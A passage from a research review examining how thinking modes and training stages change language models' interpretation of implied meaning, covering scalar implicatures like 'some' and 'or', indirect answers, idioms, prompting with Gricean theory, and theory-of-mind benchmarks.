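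Of 40 open models, 30 became more literal, four moved the other way, one shifted only in the yes-or-no format, and five showed no reliable change. A model counted as more literal if it shifted reliably on either word and passed checks on the answer format, so Olmo 3 Think 32B counts because of "some" alone. About 15 of the 40 are Qwen models and several others build on Qwen, so the 40 results are not independent.

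The closed models were less uniform. GPT-5.4 became more literal about "or" but not "some", and OpenAI's o4-mini showed no reliable change on either word.

Step-by-step prompting had a smaller effect than the thinking mode. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B chose the enriched reading of "some" 65.4% of the time. A step-by-step prompt lowered this to 46.2%, and turning thinking on lowered it to 15.4%. The larger drop with thinking on may come from what the model learned to write in that mode, or from writing more.

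### The way of asking can reverse the result

In the main question, "yes" is the enriched answer. So if thinking makes a model answer "no" more often for any reason, the model will look more literal, and if it makes the model answer "yes" more often, the model will look more sensitive to implied meaning. Kou and colleagues checked for this in three ways. They removed the speaker's sentence to see how often the model still answered "yes". They reversed the question, asking if it was still an open question whether not all teenagers criticize Guy, so that "no" became the enriched answer. They also replaced "yes" and "no" with three options: the second statement must be true, may be true or false, or must be false.

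GPT-5's shift is well supported. When the speaker's sentence was left out, high reasoning effort made the model say "yes" 26.9 points more often, which should have raised its enriched score. Instead, the score fell by 15.2 points, and by 8.8 points in the three-option format.

Across "some", "or" and words like "might", thinking raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's enriched readings by 19.2 points in the yes-or-no format but lowered them by 9.7 points with three options and by 13.0 points with the reversed question. Much of the apparent gain in the yes-or-no format therefore comes from a tendency to say "yes". Thinking does seem to have made Claude Opus 4.8 slightly more likely to give enriched readings, since its score rose with both the original and the reversed question.

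DeepSeek-V4 also moved towards the enriched reading of "some", by 8.9 points in the Pro version and 16.9 in the smaller Flash version. But Kou and colleagues tested it only in the yes-or-no format, so a tendency to answer "yes" could also explain the shift. That tendency explains the apparent gain of Mistral's Magistral Small, whose enriched readings fell by 52.9 points when the question was reversed.

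The checks weaken the result for Qwen3-8B. With the reversed question, thinking raised the model's enriched readings by 22.7 points from close to zero. Thinking pushed the model towards "no" under both wordings, so this shift must explain part of the fall in enriched readings in the main test.

Kou and colleagues rely here on the three-option format, in which Qwen3-8B's enriched readings of "some" (as "some but not all") fell by 34.0 points. In this format, the model has to judge what must be true if the speaker's sentence is true. "Not all" doesn't strictly follow from "some", so "may be true or false" is the correct answer. The fall could therefore reflect better logic rather than worse understanding of the speaker. Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20b are better evidence, because both became more literal with the original question and with the reversed one.

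Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, shows how much the format matters even without thinking. The study used 60 word pairs such as "good" and "excellent", with 100 sentences for each pair. *A Link Between Local Enrichment and Scalar Diversity* reports that the share of people who draw the inference ranges from 4% to 100%, depending on the words. A model that follows human usage should vary similarly.

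Cho tested small general-purpose models from the Flan-T5 and Qwen2 families. In one test, the model judged whether one can conclude "The movie is not excellent" from "The movie is good". In another, it chose between "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent". The Qwen2 models' results varied across word pairs in the first test. In the second, eight of nine combinations of Qwen2 model and prompt gave almost exactly the same result for every pair, often with near-perfect scores.

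Those high scores are weak evidence about implicature. "The movie is excellent" doesn't follow from "The movie is good" on any reading, so a model can pick the other option by elimination. The enriched answer is also option 1 in all of Cho's example prompts, and Cho does not report swapping the order, so a model that always chose "1" would score perfectly. Cho also compared the probabilities that models assigned to the sentences themselves, without asking a question. These correlated only weakly with the models' answers, mostly between 0.10 and 0.25.

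### When the reading changes

Cutting the reasoning off at different points shows that the literal reading usually comes late. Qwen3-8B chose the enriched reading of "some" for 35.8% of sentences with no reasoning, 52.0% after 128 tokens of its own reasoning, and 1.1% once the reasoning was complete. Kou and colleagues call this pattern "entertain, then cancel".

Limiting the length of the reasoning gives similar results. The table shows the percentage-point change from thinking off for Qwen3-8B on the smaller set of sentences.

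| Length of reasoning | "Some" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | +37.2 | +4.0 |
| 512 tokens | +5.1 | −15.2 |
| 1,024 tokens | −21.8 | −31.3 |
| Until the model stops by itself | −28.2 | −36.4 |

A little thinking can have the opposite effect from a lot of it. The rise at 128 tokens may be somewhat exaggerated, because these runs ended the reasoning with a phrase about limited time, which could encourage a quick, intuitive answer.

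Kou and colleagues report that 67.4% of Qwen3-8B's reasoning texts about "some" went from enriched to literal. This count is generous because a text qualifies if the model gave the enriched answer at any of up to eight cuts, so a text where the model wavers has many chances to be counted. The cut at 128 tokens alone supports a lower figure. At that point 52.0% of answers were enriched, compared with 1.1% at the end, so about half of the texts must have changed from enriched to literal.

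Qwen3-32B, by contrast, shows no early rise, only a fall, mostly after the first 128 tokens. The rate for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning also falls steadily, from 61.5% to 9.0%. For the Qwen3.5 models, many of the shortened texts produced no valid answer, so their curves include only the texts that did. The two measures also disagree for these models on pairs like "good" and "excellent". After the first few dozen tokens, Qwen3.5-9B gave the enriched answer 44.1% of the time, while its log-odds still favoured the literal answer.

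Kou and colleagues conclude that the results fit the default account better than the effort account. Qwen3-32B's results fit it well. Qwen3-8B's fit less well, because if "not all" were a default, it should be strongest before any thinking, but it grows over the first 128 tokens.

People don't show the late fall in these experiments. *Some Differences in Some* found that some people were consistently literal, some consistently enriched and some mixed, and that the fastest to answer were more likely to be consistently literal. But people in such experiments judge a short sentence on the spot, so their answers may be comparable only to the beginning of a reasoning text. Someone who had to write two pages on whether "some" rules out "all" might well end up reading it literally too.

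If the enriched reading appears early, a system could answer from the early part of the text. Kou and colleagues tried this on questions about what a speaker of a "some" or "or" sentence believes, using the answer after 128 tokens. On questions with an enriched answer key, accuracy rose from 1.2% to 20.5% for Qwen3-8B, and from 2.2% to 8.1% for a version of the same base model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Most answers were still literal, so the method recovers only a small part of the loss. Accuracy on the literal questions stayed the same only because the method was not applied to them.

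### What thinking improves

Thinking generally helped when the context settled what the speaker meant. Circa, for example, tests whether a model can interpret indirect answers. In one question, a speaker considering a change of job is asked "Do you want a new challenge?" and replies that work has been very boring. The model has to decide whether this means yes, no or something in between. Thinking raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on Circa by 17.5 points. On LUDWIG, another set of indirect answers, accuracy rose from 68.8% to 75.3%, but with only 95 questions the difference could be due to chance.

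The gains on other tasks were larger or more certain. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 78.5% to 89.3% on figurative language and from 49.5% to 71.8% on judging whether a presupposition survives in questions and denials. On presuppositions from naturally occurring text, it rose by 9.9 points. None of the 14 models tested on Circa and the naturally occurring presuppositions became significantly worse on either.

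Some other work on presupposition is less encouraging. Kou and colleagues cite one study in which models with stronger reasoning gave less human-like judgements about which presuppositions survive, and another in which reasoning raised scores by only 2 to 11 points on questions with a false presupposition.

The improvements make it unlikely that thinking makes models worse at implied meaning in general. More likely, longer reasoning gives the model more opportunity to apply the textbook logical definition of a word like "some". Neither "I've been so bored at work" nor "good" has such a definition. The larger Qwen3 models became slightly more likely to take "good" as "not excellent", though Qwen3-8B still did so only 10.4% of the time on pairs of this kind.

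The test that varies what the speaker knows comes closest to showing a real loss of understanding. Kou and colleagues asked a panel of annotators about 24 of their 50 scenarios. The panel judged "some" misleading whenever the speaker had checked every case and fine whenever the speaker had not. Most models' readings depended little on what the speaker knew. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B's enriched readings were only 4.2 points more common when the speaker had full knowledge. Only gpt-oss-120b clearly tracked the speaker's knowledge at low reasoning effort, with a gap of 84.0 points, and its gap shrank to 62.5 points at high effort. That is a drop in sensitivity to context and not just a different convention, but the evidence comes from one model.

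### Which stage of training makes the difference

Kou and colleagues also tested models at successive stages of training, without letting them reason. The table shows how often (%) each chose the enriched reading of "some".

| Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 75.6 | 39.7 | 53.8 | 32.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B RL-Zero, mathematics only | 75.6 | – | – | 78.2 |
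| Olmo 2 7B | 43.6 | 42.3 | 37.2 | 24.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B | – | 46.2 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Olmo 3 Think becomes much less likely to read "some" as "not all" when it is fine-tuned on reasoning text. In Tülu 3, a general-purpose model family from the Allen Institute for AI, the large drop comes with preference tuning, so training aimed at long reasoning isn't the only kind that can make a model more literal. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, applied directly to the Olmo 3 base model, barely changed how it read "some". Rewarding the base model for following instructions, or for a mixture of tasks, made it more likely to read "some" as "not all", at 89.7% and 94.9% respectively.

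Reinforcement learning may still contribute when it follows other training. Olmo 3 Think's figure fell from 53.8% to 32.1% during reinforcement learning, and Olmo 2's fell from 37.2% to 24.4%. Distillation doesn't always have the same effect either. A Qwen 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 chose the enriched reading 85.9% of the time, compared with 41.0% for the base model Kou and colleagues used. That base model may be the wrong comparison, though, because DeepSeek built the distilled model from the mathematical version of Qwen2.5.

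Thinking has less effect as the default reading becomes literal. In Olmo 3 Think 7B, thinking lowered the rate of enriched readings by 32.1 points after preference tuning and had almost no effect after reinforcement learning.

These comparisons are correlational, as Kou and colleagues say. They can show at which training stage a change appears in one model family, but not what in that stage caused it. The mathematics-only model is the most informative because it skips the other stages. Its results suggest that reinforcement learning on mathematics isn't enough by itself to make a model literal, at least in one 7-billion-parameter family. The samples are also small. The "some" scores are based on 26 sentences, so each sentence is worth almost four points, and Olmo 3's drop during fine-tuning amounts to about nine sentences.

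### Predictions that failed

Kou and colleagues set their hypotheses and success thresholds before the main runs and report every outcome. The effort account's prediction failed, since enriched readings of "some" and "or" mostly fell. The default account passed only in part. Its prediction required enriched readings to fall by at least five points in at least two of three Qwen3 sizes. Those of "some" and "or" each fell by more than that in all three. But the planned test averaged over all the implicature questions from IMPPRES, the published test set that supplied the "some" and "or" sentences. That average fell by 26.5 points in the 4B model and 9.9 in the 8B model but did not fall in the 14B model, and they count the overall criterion as failed. The prediction that thinking would lower enriched readings in small models and raise them in large ones also failed.

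They had expected the literal shift to appear during RLVR, but the results across training stages didn't support this. They had also expected words such as "technically" to mark the point where a model changes its interpretation. In Qwen3-8B, such words came before the change in only 20.6% of the texts that contained one, and they appeared in 39.1% of the texts without a change.

In people, a memory load makes literal readings more common. As a rough equivalent, the researchers turned thinking off and put 2,048 words of unrelated text before the question. The share of enriched readings fell from 22.6% to 14.2% in Qwen3-8B but rose from 14.5% to 20.9% in Qwen3-14B.

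They predicted that starting the reasoning with one sentence about the speaker's intentions would restore at least half of the lost enriched readings. For "some" in Qwen3-8B, it raised the share of enriched readings from zero to 12.8%, which is less than half of the 29.5% without thinking. A sentence of the same length about careful reasoning raised it to only 2.6%, so the content of the sentence mattered. None of the four planned remedies passed its test. A model that other researchers had trained against literal readings reached only 19.2%.

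The best-supported prediction was that thinking would improve inferences from context but reduce those from logical words. Two other predictions were never tested, including one about whether models differ across word pairs the way people do.

The researchers also wanted to score answers that models wrote in their own words, but they dropped this as a main measure because the language models doing the scoring agreed too little with the human panel. The results therefore show what models choose from fixed options. It is still unknown how often an assistant in ordinary use would take "some of the tests failed" to allow that all of them did.

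### When people's judgements are the standard

*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) compares models' judgements with people's. Its dataset, ImplicatureX, contains 271 implicatures, each with a follow-up that takes it back. In one, a speaker in a recorded telephone conversation says that some places really "nail them for tax", which suggests that not all places do. The follow-up is "I think they all do that now." Ninety people rated how likely each implied statement was, with or without the follow-up.

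Models judged whether the implied interpretation was true or false. A model counted as recognising an implicature if it gave "true" a higher probability than "false", and as recognising the cancellation if the follow-up lowered the probability of "true". The table shows results (%) for the 46 "some" sentences, with thinking off and then on.

| Model | Recognises "not all" | Same, without seeing the speaker's sentence | Recognises the cancellation |
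|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100 → 80.4 | 97.8 → 91.3 | 82.6 → 95.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.1 → 58.7 | 100 → 93.5 | 67.4 → 97.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.7 → 93.5 | 93.5 → 95.7 | 97.8 → 97.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.4 → 67.4 | 97.8 → 93.5 | 89.1 → 91.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.1 → 82.6 | 93.5 → 95.7 | 87.0 → 93.5 |

With thinking on, all five models accepted "not all" less often, though Qwen3-32B did so by only one sentence. They were at least as good at noticing when the speaker took the inference back. This fits the shift that Kou and colleagues found, with the advantage that the sentences come from real conversations. The Qwen3 models could think for only 512 tokens. When Kou and colleagues reran the test on Qwen3-8B without that limit, recognition fell further, to 65.2%, compared with 100% with thinking off.

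The control without the speaker's sentence makes the recognition scores hard to interpret. In that control, models accepted "some, but not all, places nail them for tax" almost every time. The statement is plausible on its own, so a high score needn't involve any inference about a speaker. With thinking on, GPT-5.2 accepted 93.5% of such statements in the control but only 67.4% after reading the speaker's sentence, which should have made "not all" more credible. But the question had also changed, from whether the statement is true to whether it is a true interpretation of what someone said, and the new wording may have led the model to check what strictly follows.

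People scored 100% on both recognition and cancellation, but this doesn't mean that every participant concluded "not all". An implicature counted as recognised if its average rating was above zero after the researchers adjusted for how each person used the scale, which roughly means that people found it more likely than the average item. That standard was fairly easy to meet, because half of the statements they rated came with a cancellation.

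Thinking helped much less with ordinary conversation. On 144 short exchanges written for research, it raised GPT-5.4's recognition of the implied meaning from 76.4% to 80.6%, while people scored 91.0%. On 50 exchanges from real telephone calls, the model scored 44.0% with thinking on or off, and people scored 78.0%. *PILAPS* tested eight models with their built-in reasoning off or at a minimum, and found a similar gap between written scenarios and dialogue from television comedies. The models' average accuracy on irony in English was 65.7% on the scenarios and 54.4% on the television dialogue, and on humour it was 61.3% and 41.7%.

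## Training and prompting models to explain implied meaning

The reasoning models that read "some" literally had trained mainly on mathematics, programming and other problems with checkable answers. In *Understand the Implication*, Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025) instead trained small general-purpose models on implied meaning. Their data pairs each indirect reply with a written reason for the right interpretation and another for the wrong one.

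In one example, someone who is asked "Can you make a cake?" answers "Can birds fly?" The reply means yes because the answer to the second question is obviously yes. A listener who misses this might think the speaker has changed the subject and conclude that the answer is no.

The dataset has about 66,000 items. Nearly half come from Circa, the collection of indirect answers on which thinking helped Qwen3-8B. For the rest, GPT-4o-mini wrote new replies to questions from Circa and LUDWIG. It also wrote the right reasons, after seeing the question, the reply and the correct answer. It usually argued for the right answer even when asked to defend the wrong one, so a linguist wrote 50 templates for wrong reasons, and the researchers picked one at random for each item. In one template, the reason is that the speaker gives some context but leaves the question unanswered, so the reply could mean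 no.

The researchers used two training methods. Fine-tuning shows the model a question and a reply, followed by the right reason and the right answer, and makes that text more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference tuning, uses both reasons and minimises this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(R) ÷ p₀(R)) − log(p(W) ÷ p₀(W))])

R is the right reason with the right answer, and W is the wrong reason with the wrong answer. The model being trained assigns a text probability p, and the starting model assigns it p₀. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The loss falls when the model raises R's probability by a larger factor than W's.

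For comparison, Sravanthi and colleagues trained the same models by both methods on the answers alone. The table shows the average F1 on three test sets of indirect answers. F1 is a score out of 100 that falls when a model gives an answer where it is wrong or fails to give it where it is right.

| Model | Untrained | Fine-tuned, answers only | Fine-tuned, with reasons | DPO, answers only | DPO, with reasons |
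|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 56.5 | 44.8 | 82.3 | 67.9 | 81.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 70.9 | 71.4 | 78.4 | 80.8 | 82.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 69.6 | 82.2 | 93.3 | 88.5 | 84.2 |

The paper reports that training with reasons improved accuracy by 11.12%. The figure is in F1 points, not a relative gain, and is close to the average of the six differences between training with and without reasons. More than half of the sum of those differences comes from fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B, which did worse after training on answers alone than with no training. The other five differences average 5.8 points, and one is negative.

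GPT-4o-mini wrote much of the training data and the replies in two of the three test sets, so the tests may favour models that have learned its style. Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger general-purpose model, scored 93.1 without this training, about the same as the best small model.

### The gain on other tasks

Sravanthi and colleagues then tested Gemma 2 2B on other pragmatic tasks, including presupposition and deixis (the use of words like "here" and "now" that refer to different things depending on who is speaking, where and when). The paper's figure of 16.10% is again a difference in F1 points. It is the average gain from both training methods over six datasets, not only those for presupposition and deixis.

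| Test (F1) | Untrained | Fine-tuned, answers only | Fine-tuned, with reasons | DPO, answers only | DPO, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigQA (figurative language) | 62.1 | 58.4 | 63.7 | 61.6 | 62.8 |
| FLUTE (figurative language) | 75.7 | 69.4 | 76.4 | 72.6 | 71.6 |
| IMPPRES | 39.2 | 44.3 | 46.7 | 39.0 | 42.1 |
| LUDWIG | 61.4 | 59.7 | 76.4 | 70.0 | 72.8 |
| Presupposition | 17.4 | 19.0 | 44.3 | 26.0 | 51.5 |
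| Reference, including deixis | 15.8 | 4.3 | 69.3 | 22.9 | 62.9 |

On figurative language, the models trained with reasons did barely better than the untrained model, or worse. The training data included replies to LUDWIG's questions, so LUDWIG was not entirely new to the models.

The average depends heavily on the last two rows, where the comparison scores are too low to be credible. A score of 4.3 on the reference task probably means the model rarely answered in a usable form.

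The presupposition scores are also misleading. When training included reasons, the fine-tuned model's accuracy, averaged over the possible answers, rose only from 50.9% to 57.6%. If the task has two possible answers, as seems likely from the scores, a model that always gave the same one would get 50%. The large rise in F1 therefore probably came mostly from the model no longer giving the same answer almost every time, and only slightly from a better understanding of presuppositions.

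### Did the reasons do the work?

Adding a reason to each training example also lengthens the text the model trains on from a word or two to a whole sentence. The extra text could change the model more, regardless of its content.

To test whether the content of the reasons mattered, Sravanthi and colleagues trained models on wrong reasons instead of right ones. The F1 of the fine-tuned models fell as low as 2, and the scores of the DPO models fell by 25% to 30%. Random guessing would score about 50, so the fine-tuned models had either learned to reverse their answers or stopped giving readable ones. The experiment shows that training on wrong reasons does harm, but not whether right reasons help more than harmless text of the same length, because the researchers didn't train a model on such text.

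Later work weakens the case for this method. *PragReST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to Qwen3-8B, adding GPT-4o-mini's reasons after the model's own reasoning. Accuracy rose from 80.3% to 82.8% on LUDWIG but fell from 73.4% to 69.8% on PragMega, a test that covers irony, indirect requests and polite lies.

Park and colleagues' own method comes closer to isolating what a good reason contributes. The model writes short situations with an implied meaning, a question about each and a target answer. It then judges its own questions, and the researchers discard the half it is least confident about. They prompt the model to consider what the speaker would probably have said if they had meant something else. They keep the responses whose answers the model judges correct and fine-tune the model on them without the special prompt. Finally, they apply GRPO, the reinforcement learning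 method common in puzzle training, with the model's own judgement as the reward.

The model's judgement replaces the automatic check used in RLVR. On 100 examples, it matched the human consensus 80% of the time.

As a control, Park and colleagues repeated the whole process with a general instruction to reason about the speaker's meaning in context. The table shows accuracy (%) for Qwen3-14B. MetoQA tests whether a model understands a speaker who names one thing to mean a related one, as in "the White House" for the president's staff.

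| Qwen3-14B | PragMega | LUDWIG | MetoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.7 | 82.7 | 71.8 |
| Trained with the general instruction | 84.6 | 84.3 | 76.2 |
| Trained to consider alternatives | 85.8 | 86.5 | 80.3 |
| People (estimates) | 86.4 | 86.2 | 80.0 |

Training models to consider alternatives added an average of 5.5 points, and the control added 3.0. So more than half of the gain came from practice on this kind of material, and the remaining 2.5 points came from the specific way of reasoning. Those 2.5 points are less certain, because the two trained models appear to differ by only two answers out of 169 on PragMega. The overall gain is more certain, since it held up in three separate runs and was about as large in a Gemma model and in gpt-oss-20b.

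The training also halved the number of PragMega errors that came from reading a remark too literally, from 30 to 15. Errors in which the model inferred something the context didn't support did not decrease. Mathematics scores stayed about the same, but Park and colleagues gave the model eight attempts at each problem, which could hide a drop in reliability.

### What a base model already understands

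If pre-training already teaches much of this skill, later training can add less. In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) looked for the skill in 22 models, following several model families from pre-training through fine-tuning to preference tuning.

The AltPrag test gives a model two replies to the same remark. For example, a colleague asks on a Friday, "Are you going to the gym?" In one reply, the speaker says yes and admits to having been lazy lately. The other reply is "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both mean yes, but the second is playful and assumes some familiarity. The model has to explain what the speaker intends by one reply and why someone might prefer it to the other. GPT-4.1 scores the explanation out of ten by comparing it with a reference written by GPT-4o. The test uses the 650 pairs that all three annotators approved and includes each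 pair in both orders, which makes 1,300 items.

Base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored about 6 out of 10, while preference-tuned models mostly scored 8 or more. In direct comparisons, GPT-4.1 preferred the explanations from the final version of OLMo 2 7B to the base version's 89.2% of the time. But fine-tuning alone didn't always help. For OLMo 2 32B, GPT-4.1 preferred the base model's explanations 56.7% of the time.

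The score of 6 is hard to interpret because there is no baseline for guessing. The rise to 8 may also partly reflect better writing, since fine-tuning teaches a model to write tidy explanations like those in the references. GPT-4.1's scores agreed fairly well with human ratings, but agreement was lowest for the preference-tuned models.

Yu and colleagues also tested models on an earlier yes-or-no test of implicature, where guessing scores 50%. GPT-3, a base model from 2020 with 175 billion weights, scored 57.7% in the original study. The base versions of OLMo 2 scored 70.5% to 75.5%, and a base Qwen3 model with only 0.6 billion weights scored 63.8%. Newer models may have seen some of the questions in pre-training, since the test was already public. Even so, these results make it unlikely that a model needs reasoning training to interpret a reply like Barb's.

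The amount of pre-training text seems to matter as well as the size of the model. On AltPrag, the base Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights scored 6.48, while OLMo 2 7B, which is about four times larger, scored 6.13. Alibaba pre-trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, while OLMo 2 7B was pre-trained on about 4 trillion. The two families differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't show that the amount of text made the difference.

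### What a prompt can add

If a model can infer implied meaning but doesn't do so reliably, a prompt might be enough to bring out the skill. Kim, Taylor and Kang (2023), in *Is the Pope Catholic?*, tried this by prompting OpenAI's text-davinci-003 using Grice's account of conversation. Grice's maxims hold that speakers normally try to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear. When a reply seems to break a maxim, the listener looks for a meaning that would make it cooperative.

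The prompt contained two worked examples. In one, Juan gives much the same reply about a party as Barb did. The reasoning given is that his reply doesn't literally answer the question, but assuming he is being cooperative, and given that work usually comes before parties, he isn't going. On LUDWIG, accuracy was 63% without examples, 71% with examples that gave only the answer, and 87% with the worked reasoning. The human average was 86.2%. But Kim and colleagues didn't compare this with an ordinary step-by-step prompt, so it's unclear how much Grice's theory contributed to the improvement.

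Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, gave six general-purpose models a short summary of Grice's theory or of relevance theory, without worked examples, and tested them on 520 PragMega questions. The table shows accuracy (%) for two of the models.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 84.2 | 78.1 |
| Think step by step | 87.7 | 77.5 |
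| Summary of Grice's theory | 94.0 | 87.7 |
| Summary of relevance theory | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| Grice's theory, name only | 90.2 | 79.6 |
| Invented theory, summary | 86.9 | 67.8 |
| Invented theory, name only | 90.0 | 80.4 |
| Graph theory, name only | 84.0 | 73.3 |

Ordinary step-by-step prompting helped GPT-4o but made almost no difference, or slightly lowered scores, in the other five models. This fits other evidence that it helps little outside mathematics and logic. Prompting with a summary of Grice's theory scored 3.5 to 9.6 points higher than the better of the two ordinary prompts in all six models.

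According to the invented theory, the meaning of an utterance depends mainly on how far apart the speakers are standing. A summary of it didn't help, so the content of the summaries of real theories matters. The length of the prompt or the response had little relation to accuracy. Yet for GPT-4o, naming the invented theory worked as well as naming Grice's. The invented name included the word "pragmatic", which may have been enough to make the model look beyond the literal meaning. Part of the benefit of these prompts may therefore come from indicating what kind of question the model faces, a hint it wouldn't get in an ordinary conversation.

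### Reasoning about speakers and listeners

A more formal theory, Rational Speech Acts, treats interpretation as a calculation. It starts with an imaginary listener who takes words literally. A speaker chooses words that would lead this listener to the intended meaning, and a real listener works backwards from that choice:

probability of a meaning, given the words ∝ probability that a speaker with that meaning would choose the words × prior probability of the meaning

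Suppose a teacher can say "some" or "all" of the students passed, and beforehand it is equally likely that all passed or that only some did. A literal listener who hears "some" gives each possibility 50%, while one who hears "all" is certain that everyone passed. If everyone did pass, "all" makes the literal listener twice as confident in the truth as "some" does, so the teacher says "all" two-thirds of the time and "some" one-third. If only some passed, she always says "some". A listener who takes this into account and hears "some" weighs 1 against one-third, which gives a 75% chance that not all passed.

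Tsvilodub, Gandhi and colleagues applied a version of this theory to exaggeration in *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*. If Bob says that his kettle cost $10,000, he may only mean that it was too expensive. People also use round numbers loosely, so "$50" can mean about $50, while "$48" normally means exactly $48. The researchers asked three general-purpose models how probable various prices were after such a remark, and compared the answers with people's.

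The models usually took the numbers too literally. The correlation with people's answers was 0.41 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.53 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.37 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A prompt with one worked example based on the theory raised the correlations to 0.58, 0.56 and 0.60.

The models' estimates of what kettles, watches and laptops cost correlated with people's at about 0.9. So did the predictions that Tsvilodub and colleagues calculated by putting those estimates into the theory's formulas. The models had the knowledge but didn't apply it when interpreting a remark. Prompts that mentioned only the speaker's goals, or only typical prices, worked about as well as the full reasoning. The prompts probably helped by reminding the models what to consider rather than by giving them a procedure to follow.

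The formal steps add less when a model already interprets well. In *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025), models played a game in which a listener uses a clue to guess a position on a scale, such as where "early winter" falls between hot and cold. The best models were nearly as accurate as people when they answered directly. Step-by-step prompting improved accuracy somewhat. Calculations based on Rational Speech Acts didn't improve it significantly, but they did help the models choose better clues.

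### Idioms

Idioms are a cleaner test of reasoning training because several reasoning models can be compared with the models they were built from. In *Stands to Reason*, Phelps, Wilkens and colleagues (2025) tested the distilled DeepSeek-R1 models on four idiom datasets. In three of them, the model must decide whether a phrase such as "play with fire" is literal or idiomatic in a given sentence. In the fourth, it must decide whether one sentence follows from another that contains an idiom.

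The three larger distilled models, with 14 to 70 billion weights, beat their predecessors by an average of 1.7 to 3.5 F1 points. The distilled 7-billion-weight model scored 16.7 points lower than the general-purpose Qwen2.5 model of the same size. But DeepSeek had built it from the mathematical version of Qwen2.5, which Phelps and colleagues also tested:

| 7-billion-weight model | Average F1 on four idiom datasets |
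|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 52.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled model | 62.1 |

The mathematics training caused the drop, and distillation on reasoning text then recovered more than a third of it. Comparing only the first and last models would have made distillation look responsible for the drop. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, hardly changed on average, but it was already scoring close to chance on three of the four datasets.

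Where the length of the reasoning was clearly related to accuracy, longer texts more often ended in a wrong answer, perhaps because the models wrote more about hard cases. The small models did poorly partly because they lacked knowledge. When the prompt included a definition of the idiom, the F1 of the distilled 7-billion-parameter model rose from 81.2 to 86.4 on FLUTE but didn't change on DICE, a dataset designed so that only the context shows whether a phrase is literal.

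The larger models may be close to the limit of what these datasets can measure. Annotators reviewed samples of these models' "wrong" answers and judged between a third and 60% of them valid, because the answer key was wrong or the sentence was ambiguous.

### Questions that aren't really questions

*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) keeps a question's wording the same and changes only the situation. When a timid guest asks a host beside an open window "Don't you feel cold?", the guest probably wants the window closed. In another situation, the same question could be an offer to turn on the heating. The model chooses from five interpretations, each of which would suit the question in some situation.

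People averaged 88% on 400 difficult items. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 67%, and GPT-5 and the general-purpose GPT-4o both scored 62%. The gap between people and models is probably larger here than on ordinary questions, because Arai and Ren chose these items partly because annotators and models disagreed on them.

They suggest that explicit deliberation may help, since reasoning models did better than related general-purpose models, but the closest pair gives little support for this. DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek developed from DeepSeek-V3, scored 62% and V3 scored 60%. When the prompt asked for an explanation first, R1 scored 60% and V3 scored 61%. Scores for these models varied by as much as four points between runs.

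Many of the models' mistakes came from reading too much into a question. In one item, an older sibling confidently offers to carry a younger one's heavy shopping. People took this as a kind offer, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." Models also gave too much weight to small details, such as a parent's sheepish expression. Training or prompting that only pushes a model away from literal readings could make these mistakes more common.

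Smaller models did better when prompts told them to assume good intentions, avoid strong conclusions and work through the context step by step. On the full dataset, GPT-5-nano rose from 41% to 73% and GPT-5-mini from 71% to 81%, while larger models hardly changed. GPT-4o already scored 82%, about as well as the small models did with the best prompts.

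## Questions about what other people believe

When a teacher says "Some students passed," whether that suggests not all did depends on what the teacher knows. But most of the models Kou and colleagues tested interpreted "some" in much the same way regardless of what the speaker knew. The models may be unable to work out what someone else knows, or they may be able to but not use it here. Theory-of-mind tests help separate these explanations because they include direct questions about what a character believes.

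One such test, HiToM, includes a story roughly like this. Sophia, Jacob, Lily, Lucas and Alexander are in a bathroom with a green pepper. Sophia puts the pepper in a blue bottle and leaves, and then Jacob leaves. Lily moves the pepper to a green pantry and leaves, and then Lucas leaves. Alexander moves it to a blue suitcase and leaves.

| Question | Order | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the pepper really? | 0 | Blue suitcase |
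| Where does Lily think it is? | 1 | Green pantry |
| Where does Sophia think Lily thinks it is? | 2 | Blue bottle |

Lily has a false belief because she left before Alexander moved the pepper. The second-order question also involves Sophia's false belief about what Lily thinks. Sophia left while the pepper was in the bottle and has no reason to think that Lily believes it is anywhere else. HiToM's questions go up to the fourth order, and this story has 15 places to choose from.

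### Nine models on three tests

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared nine models, counting two Qwen3 models twice, once with thinking on and once with it off. Besides HiToM, they used ToMBench, which covers beliefs, desires, emotions and intentions, and ToMATO, which asks about conversations between language models playing roles. The correct answers in ToMATO are based on what the role-playing models said their characters were thinking. The table shows accuracy (%), with the general-purpose model or thinking off on the left of each arrow.

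| Pair | ToMBench | ToMATO | HiToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o4-mini | 79.7 → 80.3 | 82.2 → 79.2 | 60.7 → 54.7 |
| GPT-4o → o3 | 79.7 → 81.8 | 82.2 → 81.7 | 60.7 → 74.7 |
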